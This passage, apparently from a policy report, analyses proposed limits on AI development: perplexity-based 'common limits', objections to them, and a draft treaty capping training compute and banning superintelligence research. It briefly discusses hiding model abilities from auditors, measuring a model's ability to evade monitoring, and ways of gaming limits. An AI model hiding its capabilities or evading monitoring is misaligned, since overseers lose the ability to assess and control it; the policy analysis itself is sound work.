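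### Measuring the model instead of the training run

A limit could apply to how good a model is, regardless of the resources used to train it. Better methods would then bring a developer to the limit sooner instead of letting it build a better model while staying under the limit. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested "common limits" of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and developers would promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

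Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

loss = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 to 50 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test data.

Loss has a practical advantage over most tests of capability for an inspector with access to a declared training run. The computer calculates it throughout training, so the inspector could stop the run as it approached the limit instead of learning afterwards that it had passed it.

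Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model's total loss over a passage is 90. If its software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. With 130 tokens, the average is 0.69, although the model is no better at predicting the text. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) raises this objection and says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove most of the problem, if everyone used the same test passages.

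Kaplan's reply to Pachocki welcomed shared measures but gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone, one of which was that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

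| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz similarly observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

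Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could cheat a limit on perplexity. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to any text containing one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would need to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. They might also have to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, as long as a competent third party judged compliance and companies could correct the rule with experience.

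Kaplan would add three measurements: the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check them. These measurements seem to capture what people are worried about better than FLOP or loss, but they all require close access to a model. A treaty could use them to decide which declared models may go ahead, but it would still need chip counts and searches to deal with undeclared ones.

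### A draft treaty that restricts research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine several of these repairs in a full draft treaty. They believe superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

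Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and sit on its executive council. Training runs would fall into three groups:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition must approve and monitor it.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

Coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites, track new ones from the factory, and check whether operators were training new models or only running old ones. The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, which might include new ways of training across scattered sites. Interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce these bans. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against states outside the agreement, and disrupt dangerous projects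 if necessary.

The forbidden range starts just below the computing power used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. At g = 6, a developer could match gpt-oss-120b with a permitted run in less than a year. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how large a run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and they would let the coalition change it later.

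The erosion formula shows why they also want to restrict research. Turned around, it gives the largest yearly gain that a treaty lasting t years can tolerate:

g = (R/C)^(1/t).

If the dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it needs 100 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. For the limit to last 20 years, requirements could fall by a factor of no more than 1.26 a year. Lowering the limit to 10²² FLOP would raise that factor to only 1.58, still below the slowest recent estimate of the yearly fall. No fixed limit on training could last for decades unless research slowed to a small fraction of its present pace.

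A research ban could have a large effect without stopping all research. It would end open publication and most company research, and few scientists would build a career on work they could never discuss. But the remaining experiments could be small. If eight chips and a handful of loyal staff are enough to discover the next Transformer, inspectors have little chance of noticing. The critics are right that know-how is hard to police in this case, and a long halt depends on the research ban more than on any other part of the draft.

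AI could make a research ban harder to verify. Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because research requires people, who may reveal what they are working on. A government that handed the work to a few hundred AI agents would need fewer scientists, and the roughly 24 chips running the agents would be hard to find. The agents would still need compute to test their ideas, which is one reason to keep the limits on chips alongside the research ban.

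Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the draft agreement's weaknesses. They think it would be technically sufficient if it took effect today, but advances in AI could undermine it. It would give up the American lead, delay useful technology, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and possibly leak secrets through verification. They say the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist, and they describe stages by which governments could build up to it.

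### If a limit only buys time

Every limit in this section loses its effect over time, moves towards ever smaller runs, or depends on a research ban that inspectors can only partly check. A critic can fairly say that they all merely postpone the problem. Some would also make it more dangerous when the limit ends. Suppose countries stop training new models for two years while researchers keep finding better methods at g = 6. When training resumes, each FLOP achieves 36 times as much as before. Capability could jump in a few months, with little time to test the new models, and a state that broke the agreement early could make the same jump alone. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised this concern about Pachocki's proposal too.

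Suppose the jump brings AI to where it would have been without the halt. A dangerous capability that would have arrived after one year then arrives after two, but one that would have arrived after three isn't delayed at all. This is the least favourable case for a halt, because developers would need time to build and test new models, and they would lack the money and experience that the missing generations would have provided.

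Larsen and colleagues answer that a backlog of unused methods makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Governments could also prevent a sudden jump in progress by lifting the limit gradually or keeping it in place. Nearly every way of slowing AI creates some backlog. A fixed FLOP ceiling lets developers use better methods immediately in permitted runs, but leaves them with more chips than they may combine in one run. A cap on research compute leaves companies with chips they could quickly switch back to research.

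The value of the delay therefore depends on what people do with it. Two years could be enough to fix many of the software flaws that AI can exploit, or to build and test the cable taps and audit rooms that a stricter agreement would need. It is much less likely to be enough to work out how to make a superintelligent system safe, which is the problem that worries Scher and colleagues.
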